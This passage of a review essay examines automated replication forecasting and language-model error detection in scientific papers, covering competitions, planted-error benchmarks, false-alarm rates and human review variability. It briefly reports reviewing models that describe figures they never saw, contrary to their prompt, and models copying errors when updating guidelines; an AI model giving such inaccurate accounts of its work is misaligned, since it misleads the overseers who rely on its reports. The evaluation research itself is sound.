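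The shortage of outcomes also made training harder. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), SCORE's main replication paper, covers 274 claims, which is a lot for replication research but very few for machine learning. A model with dozens of inputs and a few hundred examples will find chance patterns. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the earlier models had even fewer outcomes and seemed to work. Either simple models with a few good inputs work better with so little data, or the early tests made the models look more accurate than they were.

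The new fields probably hurt the models' performance too. The earlier models learned mostly from experiments in psychology and economics, whereas SCORE included criminology, education, public administration and other fields where many studies analyse existing records. Even the Penn State team's later training set, which Chakravorti and colleagues describe, drew 252 of its 402 outcomes from psychology and 99 from economics. The other eight fields had 51 in total, including two from criminology and one from public administration. A small sample means something different in a laboratory experiment than in a study of 50 US states, and a model can't learn that difference from one example in a field.

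These three explanations are hard to tell apart because nobody has varied one while holding the others fixed, but they suggest different remedies. Training directly on replication outcomes should help if human judgments were the problem. If the new fields were the problem, a system needs replication outcomes from the field where it will be used.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science's competition let outside teams try. They could use any automated method, including language models, and trained on hundreds of outcomes from earlier replication projects. They then gave each new claim a score from 0 to 1. The organisers kept the outcomes secret until the scores were in, and each round went like this:

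| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams whose best model beat a Brier score of 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate, top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points apart | 78% and 33% | 61% and 29% |

In round 1, every team did worse than a program that assigns 50% to every claim. The teams' forecasts were almost uninformative (the median AUC was 0.53), and uninformative forecasts do worse the further they are from 50%. If half of the claims replicate, a program that assigns 30% and 70% at random has an expected Brier score of 0.29, and one that picks any number between 0 and 1 at random has an expected score of 0.33. All ten teams beat a random set of this last kind.

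This result is surprisingly bad, since teams had the p-value for many of the claims. A p-value rule had been about as accurate as the markets on older replications and on the COVID-19 preprints. Perhaps p-values are less informative for SCORE's claims, or perhaps the teams' models gave them too little weight. In that round, the organisers compared the teams only with constant and random forecasts. Including a formula like Vu and Faridani's would have helped to show which explanation is right.

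Before round 2, the organisers released the outcomes from round 1 for training. Seven new teams joined and eight returned. The median AUC rose to 0.66, and median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. Always predicting success would have been right for 55% of claims. Forecasts also matched the observed rates more closely, but they were still too high for claims that failed to replicate, centring on about 0.5.

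The new training data are one plausible cause of the improvement, because they came from the same programme as the test claims. Returning teams could also have learned from their mistakes, and language models improved between the rounds. Jones (2026), who covered SCORE for *Nature*, wrote in April that newer AI systems were doing far better than SCORE's. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, was more cautious, telling Zimmer that AI was picking up "some kind of signal" but would need to be much more accurate before anyone used it alone.

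The Round 3 results suggest that Nosek was right to be cautious. The claims came from the Replicability Project: Health Behavior instead of SCORE, and only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25. The best-rated claims still replicated about twice as often as the worst-rated ones, so the models could still tell claims apart. The Center for Open Science thinks worse calibration may have mattered more. Claims with the highest scores replicated much less often than those scores implied.

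It suggests that the teams may have anchored on the replication rates of the first two rounds, which were up to 10 points higher than the rate in round 3. Anchoring can explain only a little of the poor performance. If forecasts are otherwise well calibrated but all 10 points too high, the Brier score rises by 0.1 squared, or 0.01. This could push a model from 0.245 to 0.255, but could not produce the much worse scores that some teams received. Those teams' models were probably overconfident about a kind of research they had little data on.

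Chance also played a part, because 41 claims is a small sample. A program that forecasts 30% or 70% for each claim, and is on the right side of 50% for 65% of claims in the long run, has an expected Brier score of 0.23. It would score worse than 0.25 about one time in ten on 130 claims, but about one time in four on 41. Some of the seven teams that failed to beat the baseline in round 3 may therefore have had useful models and bad luck.

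Teams could enter up to three sets of scores in round 1, and the published comparisons show each team's best model. That model may have scored highest partly by luck, so the comparisons probably overstate accuracy in the same way as the best-version figures for SCORE's human forecasts.

The organisers say that models should consistently score below 0.20 before automated prediction becomes a workable way to assess research. With about half the claims replicating, a program could reach 0.20 by sorting them into two equal groups that replicate 72% and 28% of the time, and predicting each group's rate for the claims in it. The noise in replication outcomes does not rule out scores below 0.20. In the earlier example, where half the effects were small and half were zero, a forecaster who knew which was which would score about 0.13.

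The organisers did not explain how the winning models worked in any of their three summaries, so it is hard to say whether the best teams found better evidence in the papers or just combined the p-value with a sensible average. The Center for Open Science promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, including a comparison with the SCORE systems.

### Markets where people and programs trade

If people and programs detect different things, combining them should help. Chakravorti and colleagues tested this by letting researchers trade against the Penn State team's programs. The programs are simple compared with a language model. Software first extracts 41 features from each paper, including details of its statistics, authors, journal and funding. These features locate the paper in a 41-dimensional space, where similar papers lie close together.

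Each program starts from the location of a training paper whose outcome is known. It buys only "will replicate" shares if that paper replicated and only "will not replicate" shares if it failed. It trades when a new paper lies close enough to its region and the price is acceptable. Training keeps the programs that make money, adds slightly altered copies of them, and removes the rest. The final price therefore depends largely on whether the new paper resembles past successes or past failures.

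In April 2023, 97 researchers took part in markets on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields, whose outcomes were not yet public. The markets ran for 12 hours, and prices followed the same scoring rule as in human markets. Each researcher had $25 per claim, and each program had $500 so that it would not run out of money.

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the hybrid markets matched or beat the programs alone in most fields. They base this on mean absolute error, the average gap between price and outcome. The hybrid markets had a lower error in four fields and a higher one in marketing and education.

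Their published prices support a less favourable reading. The programs alone set every price between 0.61 and 0.76, so they predicted success for all 30 claims and were right about the 17 that replicated. The hybrid markets were right about 16. The same prices give Brier scores of 0.249 for the programs and 0.246 for the hybrid markets, no better than giving every claim the average replication rate. Mean absolute error is also a poor way to compare forecasts, because forecasters can lower it by exaggerating. A forecaster who gave every claim a 100% chance of replicating would have had an error of 0.43, lower than the programs' 0.47 or the hybrid markets' 0.45.

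For 15 of the claims, the researchers also ran markets with people alone. These markets were right on 9 claims, compared with 8 for the programs and 7 for the hybrid markets. Fifteen claims are too few for these differences to show that one arrangement is better. People moved prices much further from the average than the programs did, but about as often in the wrong direction as in the right one. In psychology, for example, the hybrid price was 0.39 for one claim that replicated and 0.74 for one that failed.

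### When the outcome has leaked

A program can seem to predict a replication because the result was already in its training data. Language models are especially prone to this problem because the large replication projects of the 2010s produced papers, news stories and blog posts, many of which are probably in the models' training text. A model that predicts a famous psychology experiment will fail to replicate may be repeating a reported result. Its accuracy would then not show how well it would do on papers that nobody has tried to replicate, which are the only ones for which an overseer needs a forecast.

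Leakage can also be indirect. A failed replication may lead other researchers to stop citing the original paper or to criticise it online. If a program uses citation or social media data collected after that, the data may reflect the outcome it is supposed to predict. Papers also often contain several claims, and SCORE's 274 claims came from 164 papers. If a researcher splits claims at random between training and test sets, claims from the same paper can appear in both, and the program may do well on the test by recognising the paper.

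*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to using language models to rate properties of words, describes several ways to detect or avoid overlap between test data and a model's training text that would also work here. If the training text is open, researchers can search it for the test data. They can use data that are unlikely to be in the training text, or data published after the model's stated cutoff date, although outsiders cannot always verify that date. They can also test whether a model has memorised a particular passage.

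Keeping the outcomes secret, as the Predicting Replicability Challenge did, is safer than relying on a cutoff date. This secrecy may also partly explain why the competition's scores were so much lower than the early ones. The older text model lacked a modern language model's store of memorised facts, so direct recall cannot explain its good results. But its test studies could have resembled its training studies in ways that new claims do not.

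*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) gave language models the materials of 14 studies, had them answer as the participants, and checked whether the original effect appeared in their answers. The best F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, was 77%, but a program that called every study replicable would have scored 78% if 9 of the 14 had replicated. Simulated participants also tend to give answers that are too similar to one another, which distorts the statistical test, and a model trained on the original paper may reproduce the answers it reports.

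Results from the natural sciences suggest that prediction is hard when researchers take care to prevent leakage. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on predicting the outcomes of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. All the experiments came from studies published after March 2025, later than the models' stated cutoff dates. The models were right 14 to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. Many questions required a number or a written explanation, so these figures are not comparable with accuracy on yes-or-no replication forecasts.

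Experts were right about 5% of the time when they thought an outcome was hard to predict without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it was easy. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were right about 20% of the time regardless of their stated confidence. An overseer therefore could not have used the stated confidence of models like these to decide which predictions to rely on, though newer models may do better.

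### Prestige and topic instead of evidence

Even without leakage, a program can forecast well for reasons that have little to do with the paper's evidence. Suppose half the papers come from journals where 70% of papers replicate, and half from journals where 30% do. A program that uses only the journal and predicts 70% or 30% accordingly has a Brier score of 0.21 and an AUC of 0.70, which is higher than the median AUC in round 2 of the competition. But it cannot distinguish a strong paper from a weak one in the same journal.

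A funder choosing 100 of 10,000 papers to replicate can benefit from a rough sorting by journal or topic, because the forecasts only need to be right on average. But an overseer judging a single paper needs to know about that paper. A 30% forecast of replication based on the journal would be unfair to a careful study with a large sample, and its authors could do nothing to answer it. If a program used author data, researchers at less well-known universities would have the most to lose, because their work would start with a lower score whatever the evidence.

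A text model can still be biased when names and journals are left out, because it can infer a paper's topic and method from the vocabulary and may learn that certain topics have poor records. The presentation at Metascience 2019 reported that the text model did not show biases common to human reviewers. That is reassuring about the biases tested, but a model can have others that no reviewer shares. Rajtmajer and colleagues warn that the SCORE systems could also introduce biases and need careful evaluation before anyone uses them in practice.

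Accuracy across a whole test set cannot reveal this kind of shortcut, but researchers can look for it by measuring accuracy separately within each field or journal. They can also edit a paper and see how the forecast changes. Cutting the sample from 400 people to 40 while leaving the effect size unchanged should considerably lower the predicted chance of replication, and replacing the first author's university with a more famous one should barely change it. A model that responded the opposite way would not be basing its forecasts on the evidence, even if its AUC were high.

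### Once authors know the cues

SCORE's papers date from 2009 to 2018, when researchers had no reason to think about how a replication forecaster would score their work. If journals or funders start to use such scores, researchers will have a reason to raise them. This could improve research if larger samples raise the scores, since they are expensive to collect but make findings more trustworthy. The effect could be bad if researchers can instead raise their scores by rewriting abstracts in the style of papers that replicate, which is easy and doesn't change the findings.

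Some authors already nudge a p-value from just above 0.05 to just below it, and Vu and Faridani show that this would barely affect a forecast from their formula. In experimental economics, even lowering the p-value from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the estimated chance of replication only from 19% to 25%. Authors would gain much more from nudging a p-value just above the cutoff if the forecast used a sharp rule, such as predicting success whenever the p-value is 0.005 or less.

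But a smooth formula can be gamed as well. Its estimate of a 46% chance of replication at p = 0.005 in experimental economics depends on the size of the true effects that have produced such p-values in the past. If more researchers reached 0.005 by trying many analyses and reporting the best, the effects behind those p-values would be smaller, and 46% would be too high. Vu and Faridani raise a similar concern that stricter significance thresholds could lead researchers to search harder for analyses that meet them.

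Screening would also make a program look worse over time, even if nobody cheated. If journals rejected every paper that scored below 0.6, the published papers would all have similar scores, and the program could do little to tell them apart. An overseer would learn almost nothing new from a published paper's high score, because every published paper would have one.

The Center for Open Science is working with the University of Melbourne and Pennsylvania State University on SMART, a successor to the SCORE systems. According to *Help Contribute to Assessments of Research Credibility*, SMART aims to develop automated evaluations of confidence in research claims. Anyone who relies on a system like this will need fresh replications of randomly chosen recent papers to check that its scores still predict replication as well as they did when researchers first tested it. Since a replication can take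 years, authors may adapt to the system well before these checks detect the change.

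## How well language models find errors in papers

An error report points to a specific sentence, equation or number in a paper and explains what is wrong with it, so an overseer can check it. A program can correctly forecast that a finding will fail to replicate without identifying any such mistake.

The first automatic error finders followed fixed rules. Statcheck, one of the best known, recalculates p-values from other numbers in the paper. If a psychologist reports a t statistic of 2.10 with 38 degrees of freedom, the p-value should be about 0.04, so statcheck flags the result if the paper gives 0.01. *Potential and limitations of a large language model in the statistical review* points out that statcheck only works when authors report their results in a particular format. *Artificial Intelligence as a Safeguard for Clinical Scientific Integrity* describes rule-based tools as more reliable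 than language models on narrow tasks like this one, but unable to understand context. Language models can look for many more kinds of error, but they can also report errors that are not there.

### How planted-error tests work

To measure how many errors a model finds, researchers need papers whose errors they already know, and the easiest way to get them is to plant the errors. In an early test, which *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes, Liu and Shah put one error into each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found 7 of them. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran a much larger test:

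1. They chose 15 astrophysics preprints from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from one day in July. The training data of every model they used ended earlier, so no model could have memorised the originals.
2. They kept one unaltered copy of each paper and made three altered ones. A language model planted four errors in each altered copy, one each in the citations, the numbers, the mathematics and the general content. Across the three copies, each type appeared once as a subtle error, once as a clear one and once as a blatant one.
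3. Reviewing systems wrote a report on each copy.
4. Three language models from different companies compared each report with the list of planted errors and voted on which ones it had identified.
5. Other models, along with some ordinary code, judged whether the problems that the systems reported in the unaltered copies were real.

One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so the total was 357 errors. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal place of a figure in the abstract, while a blatant one might make a set of percentages add up to more than 100%. Citation errors ranged from slightly misquoting a value to reversing the cited paper's conclusion.

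Planting errors in papers lets researchers measure each system's detection rate (sensitivity) on the same errors. It cannot show what share of the errors in ordinary papers a system would find, because nobody knows how common each type of error is. Planted errors can also be easier to spot than natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI papers and asked people to read 50 of them. The readers thought that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences, so a model might notice the poor fit instead of the contradiction.

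Other flaws in the method make systems look worse than they are. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and found that 33 were valid, 5 were ambiguous and 2 were not errors. The model that does the matching can also miss correct answers. Teo and colleagues' judge recognised only 86.8% of the contradictions that their review system had found.

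Teo and colleagues also tested whether systems find the errors that matter most. They had a model map each paper's claims and evidence as a network, then planted contradictions at different distances from the main claim. Review systems found more of the contradictions near the main claim than of those farther away. This is encouraging because an overseer cares more about the main claim than about a minor implementation detail.

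### Models and prompts

Zubeldia and colleagues tested twelve systems, including one of their own called Skepthical. These are the overall detection rates for nine of them:

| System | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
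| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of 5 to 9 percentage points. Claude Code is an agent that uses Claude Opus 4.7 and can run programs and download papers. OpenReviewer-8B is a small model trained on about 79,000 machine learning conference reviews. It found almost no errors even in machine learning papers, so training a model to write reviews evidently does not teach it to check papers.

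One prompt asked for a referee report in a single sentence, while another gave 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The long prompt more than tripled Gemini's detection rate in astrophysics. A shorter version of the long prompt raised GPT-5.5's detection rate in that field to 68.9%, nearly eliminating Skepthical's lead.

The prompt matters in medicine too. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, researchers told models to audit published cancer guidelines, and the models flagged a median of 16.5 formal errors per document, including invalid scoring formulas that human reviewers had missed. When asked to update a guideline, the models tended to copy existing errors, such as an invalid trial number. A model asked only to summarise or update a document may therefore not have checked it for errors.

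### What code, algebra software and cited papers add

Tools helped most with errors that a calculation can reveal. With the same long prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79.1% of the numerical errors in astrophysics on its own and 91.1% with the tools in Claude Code. For mathematical errors, the rate rose from 55.0% to 71.4%. Claude Code wrote and ran 21 Python scripts with the long prompt but none with the one-sentence prompt, although it had the same tools. Tools made no clear difference in the machine-learning papers, which contained fewer equations and numbers to check.

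Citation errors were the hardest type to find in astrophysics papers, where Skepthical found 46.7% of them and no other system found more than 26.7%. Skepthical has to download the cited papers and compare them with the claims, which Claude Code could have done but never did. In machine learning, Skepthical found 53.3% of the citation errors, while three systems that had not looked up the cited papers found 58 to 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned much of that field's literature in training. More of the machine-learning errors could also be found with general knowledge alone, such as knowing who invented a well-known method.

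Skepthical also passes equations to computer algebra software, but there is little evidence that this raised its detection rate. It found 73.8% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics papers, the same share as GPT-5.5 with a one-sentence prompt and no tools. The software does produce calculations that others can rerun, which makes it easier to check whether a reported error is real.

### False alarms on unaltered papers

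Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and the judges considered 2.8% of them clearly false. For most other systems, the rate was below 10% in both astrophysics and machine learning. One exception was GPT-5.5 with the long prompt. It found the most errors in machine learning, but 9 of its 69 flags in that field (13%) were false.

These percentages are shares of flags, and the share of sound papers that receive a false flag can be much higher. GPT-5.5's nine false flags could have been spread across up to nine of the 15 machine-learning papers (60%), and Skepthical's three across up to a fifth of the astrophysics papers.

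The false-flag rates may also be too low. Zubeldia and colleagues left out tentative flags and did not count ambiguous ones as false. They used Skepthical's own mathematics module to judge every system's mathematical flags, so a module that misread an equation while reviewing a paper could misread it again while judging the flag. Even so, across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were judged false, compared with 3% of general flags. People checked the judges' work on only one paper, and only for the planted errors.

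### Omissions as a blind spot

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The models found nearly all of the first set of errors, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting text as well as changing it. One deletion removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome. Another removed a data transformation that a meta-analysis needs.

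The best single system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had preregistered the study (recorded their plan in advance) and reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask about this, because without that statement a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the best one.

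Omissions are hard to spot because nothing on the page is wrong. A reader has to know what a paper of that kind should contain and check whether it is there. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when given both the original and the edited document.

A checklist should help, because it directs the model to look for specific information that may be missing. Language models that rate trials for risk of bias often notice missing information when asked about it, and mark trials down for it more readily than people do. But a checklist may not be enough. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He and Bian, 2025) tested models on CONSORT, a standard list of what a report of a randomised trial should include. The models were good at recognising items that had been reported properly but could not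 reliably detect those that had been left out. Those models are now old, and nobody has repeated Litvak's test with the strongest models of late 2026.

### Why detection rates differ between tests

Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. Their best system split each paper into passages, had GPT-5.5 check them one at a time, and kept a running summary of definitions and claims. It found 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 with a single prompt. Litvak and Zubeldia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 caught 60 to 71% of errors in most of their tests, so the model's overall performance seems fairly stable across fields.

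Results for particular types of error vary much more between tests. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, the best system found 47.3% of small changes to equations, such as a reversed sign or a wrong subscript. GPT-5.5 found 91.1% of the mathematical errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in machine-learning papers, but these included blatant errors, such as equations whose units could not match. A claim that a model is good at finding "mathematical errors" is therefore hard to interpret without examples of the errors.

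A tool can also raise its detection rate by making more comments. GPT-5.5 found its 71 errors by making 512 comments on Litvak's 10 papers, about 51 per paper. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were right. Reviewer3 did badly in both tests, partly because it reports only a few problems that it rates as important. A busy overseer may find a short list more useful than 51 comments per paper.

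Nguyen and colleagues put their system online with Claude Opus 4.6, and users cast 407 positive and 283 negative votes on its comments. A language model classified 109 of the negative votes as complaints about false alarms and 49 as complaints about trivial points. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so the votes don't measure how often the system was wrong.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check the paper's numbers and figures. The models also gave almost every paper a high score. Human reviewers had given clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clearly accepted ones 6.8, but the models' averages were between 7.0 and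 7.2 for every group when they had only the text.

When the models reviewed papers without access to the figures, half of their reviews described the figures anyway, although the prompt told them to write "not assessable". Giving the models the figures raised the scores and lowered the detection rate. Newer models may not describe figures they haven't seen, but the result is a reason to test whether a reviewing system has used the material it comments on.

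Tests of newer models have produced much higher detection rates. The Russian news article *Large language models found methodological errors in clinical studies better than people* (Gomenyuk, 2026) describes a preprint led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. Fifteen models reviewed papers from an earlier experiment on human reviewers, as well as trials published in 2026 that contained the same 14 types of error. The models found between 53% and 99% of the errors, and Claude Opus 5.5 found the most. People had found about 27%. Two other Claude models scored the results, which could have favoured Opus 5.5, though they used a fixed answer key.

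The human figure is plausible. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into reports of clinical trials. Reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter found one or none. The best current models are clearly better than a typical human reviewer at finding errors that fit a known list. However, the 99% detection rate may not hold for unfamiliar kinds of error, and it doesn't measure false alarms.

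### Errors behind corrections and retractions

Planted errors are artificial, so researchers can instead use mistakes that scientists made by accident. Accidental mistakes take much more work to collect, which *FLAWS* (2025) gives as a reason for using planted errors in its own benchmark. For *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), Son, Hong and colleagues started with thousands of withdrawn preprints and comments on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in papers. They kept only errors that the paper's own authors had acknowledged and that a reader could identify from the paper alone. The resulting benchmark, SPOT, contains 91 errors from 83 papers. Of these errors, 59 had led to corrections and 32 to retractions.

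OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models Son and colleagues tested, with a detection rate of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. They counted a flag as correct only if it matched an acknowledged error, so flagging a real error that nobody had acknowledged lowered a model's precision. They think this was rare, because experts who examined some of the models' reports mostly found misunderstandings of the kind a student might have.

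The average combines very different results for different types of error. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, which made up 27 of the 91 errors.

Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested two systems on the 29 SPOT errors that involved equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science, in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors with a single prompt, while Google's tool, PAT, found 89.7% using the same model. PAT divides a paper into sections, spends more computing time on the difficult ones, and merges the results. In one paper on abstract spaces, Gemini alone accepted a false claim, while PAT built a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

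Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with o3's 21.1% and call the difference a significant leap forward. But o3's figure covers all of SPOT, including the images, and Son and colleagues scored the answers more strictly. A closer comparison is o3's 62.6% on equations and proofs with four attempts, since PAT also calls its model many times. This comparison still suggests substantial progress, but much less than a rise from 21% to 90% would.

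Google Search may also have helped PAT find errors. PAT uses it to check its draft reports for invented references, and a search for a withdrawn paper can turn up the notice that explains what was wrong with it. What models remember from training is probably a smaller problem than search. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models without internet access about 161 widely discussed retracted articles, and they recognised only 12 to 18% as retracted.

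Authors' own reports are better evidence that PAT finds errors nobody knew about. Google offered an earlier version to people submitting papers to STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, and ICML, a machine-learning conference. Among survey respondents, 11.6% at STOC and 35.4% at ICML said PAT had found a significant theoretical problem that took more than an hour to fix. Only 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. The tool reviewed over 4,700 papers but the survey had 857 responses, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

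### Scans of the published literature

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for unknown errors in 2,500 published papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. One GPT-5 call listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and a second removed those that seemed to be false alarms. The system flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

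The researchers examined all 316 flags from 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. They had built the system and could see its explanations, so independent experts might have confirmed fewer. All 60 papers also had at least one flag for a potentially serious mistake, so precision could differ in other papers. In a separate test, the system found 60% of 90 planted errors. If both rates apply to the whole scan, an average paper contains about 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 = 6.5 objective mistakes.

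Most of the mistakes were minor, but some were not. One paper described a dataset of about 300,000 items as having 30 million. GPT-5 caught this without a search tool, so it must have learned the true size in training. Another paper contained an invalid step in the proof of a theorem.

Thelwall's study shows that the share of flagged papers means little without such a check. The same three open-weight models looked for "clear errors" in the methods of articles from eight journals and reported them in 58% to nearly 100% of articles, depending on the journal and the model. The rate depended much more on the model than on the journal, which suggests that it reflects the models' tendencies more than the quality of the articles. In an informal check of 30 articles, Thelwall found only two claims of error that seemed plausible. The others were wrong or concerned slips such as a missing decimal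 point.

Errors reported by a better model still need checking. In November 2026, a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. The post mentioned 50,000 audited papers, but *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) explains that nearly all of them had received only a shallow screening for things like plagiarism and retractions. The 872 reported errors came from 659 papers. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, looked at a few of the claims about papers he knew. In the first, Claude objected to a statement that simulations matched observations. Torrey considered the statement generous but supported by the evidence, and Claude's proposed correction relied on a calibration that specialists generally avoid. The post's total is therefore not a count of confirmed errors, though a few examples cannot show what share of the 872 are wrong.

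Language models seem to do better in mathematics, perhaps because it is easier to check whether a reported mistake is real. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen papers in familiar areas of research. The AI reported a mistake in five of them, including one of Castillo-Ramirez's own, and all five were real. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from one of the field's most selective journals into a language that a computer can check. In an audit, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found that seven of the papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. They also found mistakes in 11 of the translations. The researchers reviewed the findings by hand.

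These results contrast with the high rate of false mathematical flags in Zubeldia and colleagues' test. The models here were newer, and specialists chose the papers and judged the answers. Five flags are too few to establish precision, since a system whose flags are right 60% of the time would get all five right about one time in 13.

### When serious flaws are rare

Suppose an appraiser screens 1,000 papers, of which 5% have a flaw serious enough to undermine the conclusion. It detects 70% of the flawed papers and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones:

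| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously flawed | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 130 flagged papers, or 27%, are seriously flawed. An overseer who rejected every flagged paper would reject nearly three sound papers for each seriously flawed one.

Reducing false alarms would make the appraiser's flags much more reliable, while better detection would barely help. If the appraiser found 99% of the flawed papers and still wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones, about 34% of its flags would be correct. If it still found only 70% of the flawed papers but wrongly flagged just 2% of the sound ones, about 65% would be correct. Most planted-error tests measure detection much more carefully than false alarms, so they provide little evidence about the false-alarm rate, which matters more here.

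Running a model repeatedly can make the problem worse. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists 10 possible problems per run and has a 10% chance of including a critical error. After ten runs, someone has to read about 100 possible problems to find one critical error.

Bianchi and colleagues found that 83% of their system's flags were correct. The figure could be that high because they counted any objective mistake, and almost every paper seems to contain some. Serious flaws are rare, so an overseer should not apply that figure to a claim that a paper's main conclusion is wrong.

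An unflagged paper is less likely than average to be seriously flawed, but how much less depends on the kind of flaw. In the example, 15 of the 870 unflagged papers are seriously flawed, so the chance of a serious flaw falls from 5% to 1.7%. If the flaw is an omission that the appraiser never detects, the chance stays at 5%.

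## Language-model peer reviews compared with those of human reviewers

Reviewers for a journal or conference look for errors and judge whether the work is new and important, and most also recommend accepting or rejecting it. Researchers can test an AI reviewer by comparing its verdicts with those of human reviewers, but human reviewers often disagree about the same paper.

### How much human verdicts vary

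In 2014 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) gives the decisions on the 166 papers that both committees reviewed:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The second committee rejected 21 (49%) of the 43 papers that the first had accepted. If it had accepted the same number of papers at random, it would have rejected about 73% of those 43. The committees therefore shared some sense of quality, but not much (kappa = 0.33).

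The two committees agreed on 123 of the 166 papers, or 74%. A reviewer who rejected every paper would have matched the first committee on the same number. An AI reviewer that matches 74% of human decisions could therefore be as good as a second committee or could be rejecting every paper.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed on 23% of them. Again, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

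*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) attributes half of the variation in the 2014 reviewers' scores to subjective differences between reviewers. Seven years later, accepted papers' scores were unrelated to how often they had been cited, though among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which makes a relationship harder to detect, and citations measure influence more than trustworthiness. Still, the result gives little reason to treat a reviewer's score of a good paper as ground truth.

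A verdict also leaves out the reasons behind it. Two reviewers may both recommend rejection, one because of a real flaw and the other because of a misreading. An overseer deciding whether to believe a paper needs to know which criticisms are right.

### Criticisms judged one at a time

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had experts judge individual criticisms. They chose 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. For each paper, the journal had published the human reviews and the paper's authors had posted the pre-review manuscript, so AI systems could review the same version as the human reviewers.

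The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each could open the manuscript, supplementary files and code, run programs, and search the web, except for the publisher's sites. Each wrote up to five criticisms per paper, with supporting quotations. Forty-five scientists from matching subfields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews. They judged whether each criticism was correct and clear. If it was correct, they rated its significance from 0 to 2 and then judged whether it came with enough evidence. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

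The last column below gives the share of criticisms that were correct, had the highest significance rating and came with enough evidence.

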